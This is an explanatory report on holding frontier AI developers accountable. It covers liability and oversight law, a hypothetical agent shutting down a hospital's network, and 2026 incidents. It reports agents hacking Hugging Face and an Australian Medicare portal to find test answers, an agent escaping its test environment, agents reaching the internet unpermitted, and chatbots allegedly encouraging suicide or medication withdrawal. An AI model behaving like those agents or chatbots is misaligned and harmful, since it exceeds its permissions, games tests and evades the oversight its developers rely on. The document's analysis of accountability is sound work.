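# Holding advanced AI developers accountable: what is demanded, who opposes it, and why some public statements leave it out

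## What does it mean to hold an AI developer accountable?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify them as frontier developers by the computing power they use in training, their revenue, or both. Many other businesses build products on these models, including agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by running commands, sending messages or spending money without a person approving each step. Legislators, academics and campaigners want frontier developers to answer for the harm that such systems cause or risk. Much of the argument is in the United States, where state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, on subjects from deepfakes to rogue systems. Almost 150 became law, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026).

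The demand is easy to support in general terms. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of the European Union's institutions, Mark Bovens described accountability as a concept "that no one can be against" and complained that it had come to cover almost any kind of good behaviour. He defined it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a body he called a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

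Accountability for an AI developer has four parts: someone who must answer, someone they answer to, a standard with evidence the other side can check, and a consequence for falling short. Other writers divide the relationship slightly differently. *LAAF* (2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability in applications built on language models, lists questioning as a separate element and holds that the relationship exists only when every element is present. Clause 61 of Magna Carta, an example from Kun's *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), has them all. It made the king of England answer to twenty-five elected barons. The charter was the standard, any four of the barons could bring him a complaint and claim redress, and if he gave none, the barons could use force.

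Scholars have disagreed about whether accountability requires the possibility of a sanction. Some hold that an actor who must report and defend its conduct is already accountable. Bovens argued that an actor who faces no possible sanction is merely supplying information. The stricter view is more useful when applied to AI companies, which have strong commercial reasons to carry on after giving a bad answer if there is no penalty.

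### What a published safety policy lacks

Several frontier developers publish a safety policy, a document that lists the dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Suppose a developer has such a policy and no outsider checks or enforces it. The company has made commitments it should answer for, and there is a standard to judge it by, though the company wrote that standard and can change it. But no specific person or body has the right to question the company, the only evidence is what it chooses to release, and it faces no penalty for breaking its commitments.

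Bovens's definition of accountability includes journalists among the possible forums and the ruin of a public career among the possible consequences, so a defender of voluntary policies could argue that a damaged reputation is a penalty. But reputation depends on what outsiders find out, and here the company largely controls that. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, made a similar point in its 2024 *AI Accountability Policy Report*. The report describes a chain in which information supports independent evaluation, and evaluation leads to consequences through liability or regulation. It describes disclosure as only an input, whose effect depends on liability rules, regulation, and whether customers can use what they learn.

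The missing parts of accountability can be added separately. Under California's SB 53, the state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own published framework for up to $1 million, as Curl and Rozenshtein note. This adds a forum and a consequence, but the company still writes the standard. Some developers have promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which improves the evidence but adds no power to act on it. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) contrast such evaluators with bank supervisors, who are not paid by the bank and can move from a question to a warning to an order. An evaluator inside an AI company can look and warn but cannot stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a named person on the record for every consequential decision, though they concede that a record alone provides only an explanation.

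### Liability after harm and oversight before it

AI developers could face real consequences through two kinds of mechanism, liability and oversight. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, or be punished for it, after it has happened. Oversight consists of duties that apply before harm happens, such as testing a model before release, submitting to an independent audit or obtaining a licence. Liability is one part of accountability, as *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) also describes it, though people often use the two words interchangeably.

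Unlike oversight, liability can compensate injured people and cover harms that no rule-writer foresaw. Oversight can halt a release or force a repair before anyone gets hurt, which matters most where no payment could undo the damage. It can also bind a company that has too little money to be deterred by a lawsuit.

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) named four considerations for choosing between the two: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay in full for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, these considerations conflict. A developer usually knows its model better than any agency does, which is a reason to make the company pay for harm and let it choose the precautions. But the harm could exceed what the company can pay, and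 victims might never trace it to a particular model, which are both reasons for regulation. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that neither tool alone reduces risk by the right amount and that using both is generally better. His model is not about AI, and how much to rely on each tool depends on facts about the industry that the model takes as given.

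This division by time is rough. The threat of damages also influences a company that wants to avoid them before any harm occurs. Incident reporting, a duty to tell an authority about serious failures within a set time, begins after something has gone wrong, but it belongs with oversight because it informs a regulator rather than compensating anyone.

### The legal terms

Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. It is the ordinary rule for accidents in American law, and the injured person has to prove both that the other party was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. The meaning of reasonable care is unsettled for companies that train frontier models.

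Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes whether or not it took care. Courts have traditionally applied this rule to only a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The person suing must still show that the defendant's activity caused the harm, but does not have to show what the defendant should have done differently.

Product liability makes the maker of a product liable for harm caused by a defect in its design, an error in manufacturing a single item, or the lack of a proper warning. Under any liability rule, a court may also award punitive damages, which are money beyond the victim's loss, to punish and deter especially bad conduct. Every rule is less effective against a company that is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay what it owes because the harm exceeds its assets and insurance.

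A safe harbour shields a company from liability if it has met stated conditions, such as passing an audit. The economic case for it starts from the premise that courts make mistakes. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) argues that unpredictable lawsuits discourage useful activity along with the harmful kind, so a society may do better to assess the risks beforehand and set safety standards. It argues that meeting the standard should remove liability altogether in some situations and only reduce the penalty in others. This assumes that an authority can set a sensible standard, which is disputed for frontier models.

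Preemption is when federal law overrides state law. In the United States, accident law is mostly state law, and the main statutes on frontier developers are also state laws, so a federal law could remove duties from developers as well as impose them. Floor preemption is a milder version that overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one.

### From the developer to the injured stranger

A developer trains a frontier model, and a deployer is the business or person that builds it into a product or service. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. A user then gives the product a task, and the result may injure a third party who had no part in any of this.

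*LAAF* holds the developer accountable through its test reports and model documentation, the application's builder through its logs and design choices, and the deploying organisation through its policies and audit trails. Nobody in this chain sees the whole system. Curl and Rozenshtein argue in developers' favour that a general-purpose model may sit inside hundreds of applications its makers never envisioned, and that it may be unfair to blame them for one application's failure or one user's misuse.

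Developers, deployers and users can settle much of the liability among themselves by contract. A developer can cap what it owes a deployer, or make the deployer promise to cover claims, and a user accepts terms of service. An injured third party has no such contract, so any protection they have must come from the general law. They did not choose the model, could not have asked for a safer one or a lower price, and received no warning. They also bear the loss first, and the developer and deployer each have a reason to blame the other. Recovering the loss may be slow, expensive and uncertain, as Curl and Rozenshtein observe.

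### The hospital case

In a hypothetical case, a business rents access to a frontier developer's model and uses it to build an agent that maintains computer networks. An employee tells the agent to fix a fault. While doing this, the agent gets into the network of a hospital that has never dealt with the business or the developer, and shuts down the hospital's computers. Doctors lose access to records and monitoring for several hours, and patients are injured.

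*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of such an event into three groups. The fault may lie in how people trained or set up the system, in its surroundings (a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, or a tool with too many permissions), or in the agent's own handling of the task, as when it misreads a request. To tell these apart, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about its tools. In the hospital case, a court or regulator would need roughly the following.

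| Fact | Why it matters | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did, command by command | Whether the agent caused the shutdown | The business, in its logs; the hospital, in its server records |
| The instructions and other text the agent was working from | Whether the employee, the business or an outside attacker set it on this course | The business, if it saved them |
| The agent's tools and permissions, and who could have stopped it | Whether the business took care | The business |
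| Which version of the model was running | Whether anyone can reproduce the behaviour | The developer |
| How the developer trained and tested the model, and what earlier warnings it had | Whether the developer took care | The developer |
| What the developer told the business about the model's limits | How to divide the blame between them | Both companies |
| How the shutdown led to the injuries, and what backups existed | Whether the harm followed from the shutdown, and how much of it | The hospital |

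The patients have almost none of this information, and a regulator starts with little more. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) works through a comparable hypothetical incident at a financial firm. The firm using the model can study its own logs and replay the parts of the system it controls, but it cannot inspect the model. The developer can look for a cause in the training data. An outside regulator sees only the inputs and outputs and has to test a substitute model, which supports much weaker conclusions. There is no standard procedure for getting the developer to disclose more.

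In an American lawsuit, a judge can order the companies to hand over records, which narrows the gap, but they can't hand over records that nobody kept. The exact text an agent was processing when it acted is often lost soon afterwards, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that material planted by an attacker may be gone by the time the incident ends. The developer may also have updated the model since then without telling anyone. Even full access may not be enough to explain a failure. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering in April 2025, as Ezell and colleagues recount, the company could offer only a hypothesis about which training changes were responsible.

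A lawsuit over the hospital could therefore depend on whether an earlier rule had required the two companies to keep logs. Oversight makes liability easier to enforce in this way, but a company can support one without the other. A large developer can absorb the cost of mandatory testing more easily than its smaller rivals can, so it might welcome a testing law while fighting any rule that would make it pay the patients. It might even offer to accept mandatory testing in return for a safe harbour from liability. Another developer might prefer the courts, where a claimant has to prove causation, to an agency that could delay its next model.

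Academics with no commercial stake are divided in the same way. Curl and Rozenshtein cite Gabriel Weil, who considers liability the most suitable tool for regulating AI, while Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff stress its limits and want stronger transparency requirements. All three want developers to be accountable for what they build. Knowing whether a company or scholar supports accountability is therefore not enough to predict how they will respond to a given bill. Their response depends on whether the bill imposes duties before harm occurs, requires payment afterward, or trades one for the other.

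## What has happened when a developer's system did harm?

AI developers have faced courts and parliaments over two kinds of harm. Since 2024, families have sued over deaths and breakdowns that they blame on conversations with chatbots. In 2026, developers also admitted that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. These break-ins were similar to the hospital case, but caused no known physical injury. One group of families has settled on undisclosed terms, and most of the other cases are at an early stage. Developers themselves decided on most of the changes they have made.

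### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit flaws in software. During the tests, agents running on these models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets, looking for the answers to the tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained full control of at least one, collected credentials for production systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some also copied private test material into a public dataset. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The company said the only customer content involved was five datasets with apparent links to the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents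 Hacked Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and the company publicly admitted its part on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

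An OpenAI team had seen warning signs in late May, when it noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant these signs were. OpenAI also concedes that it did not monitor these tests with a system it already used on much of its other work. The company estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

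Afterwards OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible, tightened the isolation of its test environments and extended the monitoring. It also paused one stage of training for its latest models intended for release, which it says caused significant cost and delay. OpenAI announced these steps as its own decision, and it also set the terms of the outside investigation.

The investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total, and that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI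 publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That week included the attack but not the warnings in May or the company's decisions after the alert. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* at the online forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for these terms. The commenter wanted a neutral investigator with the kind of access that America's transport safety board has after a crash, and a law to compel that access if companies would not volunteer it.

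### The suits over OpenAI's agents

Hugging Face, whose system was breached, has no part in the lawsuit that a legal nonprofit brought against OpenAI in September, and its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there was no malicious intent, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*.

That nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), accuses OpenAI of knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers without permission, in violation of California's computer crime statute. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST also relies on a Californian law, in force since January 2026, that prevents a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The law helps LASST but does not prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and the company maintains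 that no human directed the agents.

LASST also has to show that it has the right to sue. It says it was harmed because it diverted resources from its normal work to explain the incident to regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. It wants a court order that would keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and change how the company develops AI. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

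On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a broader case against OpenAI's foundation and its operating company, accusing them of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. According to IBTimes UK, Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, although it had publicly reported only 27. The larger number does not mean 80 successful attacks. He also cites an episode on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, in which an agent got out of its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run allegedly continued for another two hours. No court has tested these allegations. The state wants civil penalties, an injunction and an order to end the alleged nuisance.

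### The Australian Medicare portal

When the Hugging Face attack happened, OpenAI's agents had already entered Australian government websites, but nobody outside the company knew. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal agent without the usual safeguards broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. It retrieved public data and non-public files. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

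Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and messages, which the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of past training and testing. It told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff found the email the following afternoon, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

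Officials did not rush to disclose the breach either. They rated its impact as low, and the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to say nothing in public without mutual agreement. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and complained about OpenAI's delay.

On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and accepted that it should have shared partial information much sooner. He promised immediate notice in future and a review of agents'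 tests going back to November 2025.

Answering the committee's questions, Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The company confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state websites. It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents did things their users did not intend.

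The government planned new laws rather than bringing a case against OpenAI. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including that it consider mandatory incident reporting and options for a criminal offence of failing to prevent such conduct. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government did not release the review's findings. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that Albanese also promised a regulator with power to impose significant penalties, under legislation planned for 2027.

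### Anthropic's disclosure

OpenAI's admission in July prompted other developers to come forward, including Anthropic and Google. Anthropic announced on 30 July that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security evaluations going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that month that one model had released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

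OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents were in tests or training that the developers themselves ran, not carrying out attacks that a customer had ordered. Each developer was therefore also the deployer and the user, which makes blame much easier to divide than in the hospital case.

METR has documented dozens more such incidents across all the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. At the Australian hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards said the company had found no case of its agents entering the country's government websites.

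### Deaths and chatbots

The suits over chatbots have gone further than those over agents, and one has produced a ruling on whether product liability law applies to chatbots, which matters to the whole industry. Developers can argue that it doesn't apply because a chatbot is a service rather than a product, or because its replies are speech that the US Constitution protects.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*). Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot on the app, which lets users talk to invented characters. Her claims included defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

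In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where the complaint concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where it concerned the ideas expressed in a conversation. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families without disclosing the terms, so no jury decided whether the design caused the death. No appeal court reviewed the ruling, and other judges may follow or ignore it. By the time of the settlement, Character Technologies had stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters.

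*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025. They accuse the company of distributing a defective product that gave their son instructions for suicide, and of failing to warn parents about known dangers. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company blames his "misuse" of the product and points to terms of service that forbid users to seek advice about self-harm. OpenAI also cites his earlier suicidal thoughts and says he asked people around him for help. The family's lawyer replied that Raine had used ChatGPT the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

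After the Raines sued, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, though it relaxed some related restrictions on mental health a month later. Seven more families and users sued in California that November.

In another pair of cases, the victim was not the person using the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, and both estates allege that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her. Adams's estate sued in a California state court, where a judge later joined the case with a dozen others. Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the federal case merely because the state case was already under way. He did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.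 Of these cases, the Adams claim is the closest to a claim by an injured stranger, because she had accepted no terms of service that OpenAI could cite against her.

In May 2026, the parents of a student who died of an overdose sued, saying ChatGPT had advised him on mixing drugs, according to Field's *ChatGPT Gave Student Fatal Drug Advice, Parents Say* (2026). In October, the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, sued over his suicide. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that they want damages and limits on children's access until an independent party verifies that ChatGPT is safe for children. Their lawyers also filed two suits for people who say months of conversations with ChatGPT made them psychotic, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026).

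Another suit filed in October concerns Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy and died after she stopped taking her medication. Her parents allege that ChatGPT planned the withdrawal and urged her to hide it from her doctors. They point out that OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, the Model Spec, bars users from overriding the limit on reproducing copyrighted text but gives less authority to its guidance on medical advice. They argue this shows that OpenAI knew how to build the safeguard their daughter needed. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* notes that OpenAI had not yet answered in court. OpenAI has since withdrawn the model she used.

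### Government inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has looked at both kinds of harm. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children. A year later, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It normally obtains an order requiring the company to change the practice, and can seek money if the company later breaks that order.

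In September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, Axios reported. Congress can demand documents and testimony but cannot impose a fine for the breach. Republicans lose control of the Senate in January 2027, and any new subpoena after that would need support from the Democratic majority.

The European Commission enforces the European Union's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from them without accusing them of wrongdoing, and to fine a company that withholds it or gives a misleading answer. The Act mainly covers models on the European market, so the Commission might have trouble applying it to an attack by a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

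| Case | Harm admitted or alleged | How it became public | Court or authority | Consequence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Break-in to production systems; some private data taken | Hugging Face, 16 July 2026; OpenAI named itself on 21 July | Suits by LASST and California; Hawley's investigation | Suits pending; OpenAI paused some training and tightened security |
| Medicare portal | Access to non-public files | Prime minister, 24 September 2026 | Parliamentary inquiry; government review | Apology; new law planned |
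| Anthropic's agents | Breaches of three organisations | Anthropic, 30 July 2026 | FTC investigation of several developers | Anthropic halted some tests and training |
| *Garcia* | Death of a 14-year-old | Lawsuit, October 2024 | Federal court, Florida | Undisclosed settlement; limits on under-18s |
| *Raine* | Death of a 16-year-old | Lawsuit, August 2025 | State court, California | Suit pending; new limits for minors |
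| Adams and Soelberg | A killing and a suicide | Lawsuits, December 2025 | State and federal courts, California | Suits pending |
| Overdose, Wan and Habib cases | Three deaths | Lawsuits, May and October 2026 | State courts, California | Suits pending |

### Late notice and the developer's own account

OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach 83 days after it happened. There is no record that the company knew about the breach during the first 54 days. It then waited another 29 days before emailing the government. A duty to report incidents could have shortened only the second period. To shorten the first, OpenAI would have had to check what its agents were doing at the time, rather than two months later. In the Hugging Face case, the company already had some of the information in May, but it did not reach the right people.

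Outsiders found out about the agent incidents largely because the developers told them. Hugging Face detected its intruder but could not identify it, and Services Australia detected nothing. Even California's figure of more than 80 incidents, which Bonta uses to accuse OpenAI of reporting too few, comes from what OpenAI told his investigators. METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's findings.

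OpenAI deserves some credit for its disclosures. It published unflattering details about the Hugging Face attack and is spending more than $500,000 a day searching for further incidents, according to Information Age. But a company that reports many incidents may look worse than one that has not searched for them, and outsiders currently have little way to tell whether a company with no reported incidents has looked for any.

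Families suing over chatbots are in a better position, because a conversation leaves a written record that relatives may be able to find. The Raines quoted their son's chats in their complaint. OpenAI accused them of quoting selectively and gave the court fuller logs under seal, so the judge, but not the public, can compare the logs with the complaint.

### No penalty yet, or no penalty possible

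There has been no penalty in California yet, mostly because the cases are recent. The families can still win damages, and the state can still win its injunction. The state is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, less than OpenAI's daily spending on its search. If each of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered counted, it would be $88 million.

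In Australia, by contrast, OpenAI is not expected to face consequences for the Medicare breach, and the agent broke no current law, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a press report republished by Head Topics. The report says there was no criminal investigation because, as the federal police told parliament, nobody had formally reported a crime. It is therefore unclear whether a prosecutor could have found an offence.

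The delay in telling the government is a clearer example of a gap in the law. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could decide for themselves whether to report such a breach, according to The Standard. No reporting deadline therefore applied when OpenAI waited 29 days. The planned law would set one for future incidents and is expected to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties.

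## Who would pay under each liability rule?

If the patients in the hospital case sued in the United States, they would have to rely mainly on ordinary accident law. Congress had passed no statute on liability for AI agents by November 2026, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. But Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) reports few precedents on who pays for damage by a rogue agent or how careful its developer has to be. Several legislators and campaigners have proposed clearer rules, but their proposals differ on which company should pay, for which injuries, and what proof to require.

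### Negligence

A negligence claim succeeds only if the claimant shows four things: a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury that the law recognises, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. Keith (2026) reports these requirements in *Panel*, an account of a discussion among lawyers and technology experts in Washington.

American courts generally expect anyone whose activity creates a risk of physical injury to take reasonable care, which helps the patients show that the developer owed them a duty. The developer could reply that the business created the risk by giving an agent access to a network, and that a supplier has no general duty to control its customers. Eastland reports that Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, considers it unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm. The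 hospital's claim for lost income would be weaker than the patients' claims, because many states do not let a stranger recover purely financial losses in negligence.

A court can decide whether the developer took reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand wrote this as an inequality, under which a party is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose monitoring would have cost the developer $1 million and removed a 2 per cent chance of a $100 million accident. The expected loss is $2 million, so leaving out the monitoring would be negligent.

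Nobody has a reliable figure for P for a frontier model, and the patients would have to identify a precaution that would have prevented the harm. They could point to what other developers do or to the developer's own safety policy, so a voluntary promise that no regulator enforces may still count against the developer in court.

After the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic admitted in 2026, a developer would struggle to argue that a similar break-in was unforeseeable. The patients would still have to show that the developer's precautions were unreasonable.

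### Product liability

The patients could instead claim that the agent, or the model inside it, was a defective product. They would first have to persuade the court that it was a product. In *Garcia*, the judge accepted this for the design of a chatbot app. She followed a similar ruling in the social media litigation, according to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, so her reasoning has some support outside AI. A model that a business rents over the internet is less like ordinary goods than a consumer app is, but a developer would find it harder to defend a command that shuts down a server as protected speech than a chatbot's conversation.

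The patients would then need to prove a defect. A manufacturing defect fits badly here because every copy of a model is the same. A claim about warnings would depend on what the developer told the business, since the patients could not have acted on a warning. The remaining option is a design defect, which in many states requires showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. For a language model, that could mean showing that different training, or tighter limits on its tools, would have prevented the shutdown without making the product much less useful. An expert would have to do much of the same work as in a negligence case, even though lawyers call this form of liability strict.

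It may also be unclear whose design was at fault. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points out that AI systems can change after release, and that data providers, developers, deployers and users all affect how they behave. Even if a model does not learn from its users, the developer can replace it with a new version, and the business may have changed the agent's instructions or tools the week before the harm occurred.

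The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would apply product liability to AI under federal law. Stone (2026) explains in *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* that developers would be liable for defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty, and deployers for harmful misuse. Individuals, groups of claimants and attorneys general could sue in federal court. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, the rules would cover any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm happened earlier. The patients would no longer have to argue that software is a product, but they would still have to prove what was wrong with it.

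### When a user or deployer comes in between

Under either kind of claim, the patients would have to show that the developer's failure caused their injuries, even though a business and its employee acted in between. A court may hold that the developer is no longer responsible if an intermediary did something wrong that the developer could not have foreseen. Keith reports that the Washington panellists expected particular difficulty where a user deliberately directs an agent to do wrong, where several people have modified an open model, or where nobody intended the harmful act.

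A pending New York suit, *St. Clair v. X.AI*, raises the problem of deliberate misuse. A woman alleges that xAI's chatbot, at users' request, altered photographs to show her in sexually explicit images. Stone notes that she has sued only the developer and has not identified the users. Her claims include strict liability for design, manufacturing and warning defects, negligence, public nuisance and violation of her privacy. The developer can blame the people who typed the requests. In the hospital case, the employee made an innocent request, so the developer would have to point to some other fault, such as excessive permissions.

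The business is easier to hold liable under present law. Under the Restatement, an influential summary of American agency law, a computer program is an instrument of the person using it, so the business cannot treat its agent as a separate wrongdoer. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, which had denied responsibility for incorrect advice from its website's chatbot. Dickinson Wright discusses both and describes a major AI provider whose commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

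Such a term does not bind the patients, who can still sue the developer, but it may determine which company ultimately pays. Suppose a jury awards $10 million and assigns 70 per cent of the blame to the business, which is bankrupt, and 30 per cent to the developer. In a state with joint and several liability, each defendant owes the whole sum, so the patients can collect all $10 million from the developer. In a state where each defendant owes only its own share, they get $3 million. If the business is instead solvent and has promised to cover the developer's losses, the developer may end up paying nothing.

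The patients' case might not reach a jury. A federal judge can dismiss a complaint before the companies have to hand over their records if it lacks plausible factual allegations. Patients who do not know which model was running, or what its developer knew, may find it hard to make such allegations.

State attorneys general can sue under consumer protection law without an injured claimant. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and Altman personally. According to Dickinson Wright, he wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without third-party-approved safety guardrails. Such an order might prevent another accident but would not compensate people already injured.

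### Hacking law and the AI Agent Accountability Act

If a person had broken into the hospital's network, prosecutors would turn to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Its central offences require intentional or knowing access without permission. Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, would not expect charges under the current Act for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face.

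But Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that the reports on Hugging Face would read like a criminal's confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee." Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer, argues that after several incidents, a developer can no longer claim ignorance. Kajunju's argument is stronger for showing that a developer knew of the general danger than that it knew of any one break-in, because a company may know that its agents sometimes hack without knowing that one of them is currently entering a hospital's network.

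Senator Hawley and a Democratic colleague, Chris Murphy, want to close this gap with the AI Agent Accountability Act. Hawley previewed the bill at a hearing on 30 September 2026 with an example close to the hospital case, an agent that crashes an emergency room, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the two senators have since introduced it.

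The bill sets a separate test for each company in the hospital case. The business, as the agent's operator, would fall under the hacking law if it knowingly ran an agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss. The developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack, and it failed to add reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either company, MeriTalk reports.

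The legal test for the developer is close to negligence, with prison as a possible penalty. A prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone intended the break-in. Almost every frontier developer has reason to know that its models can hack, since the companies test for this ability themselves, so a trial would mostly concern whether the safeguards were reasonable. The developer could also defend itself by showing that it had no reason to know of the ability.

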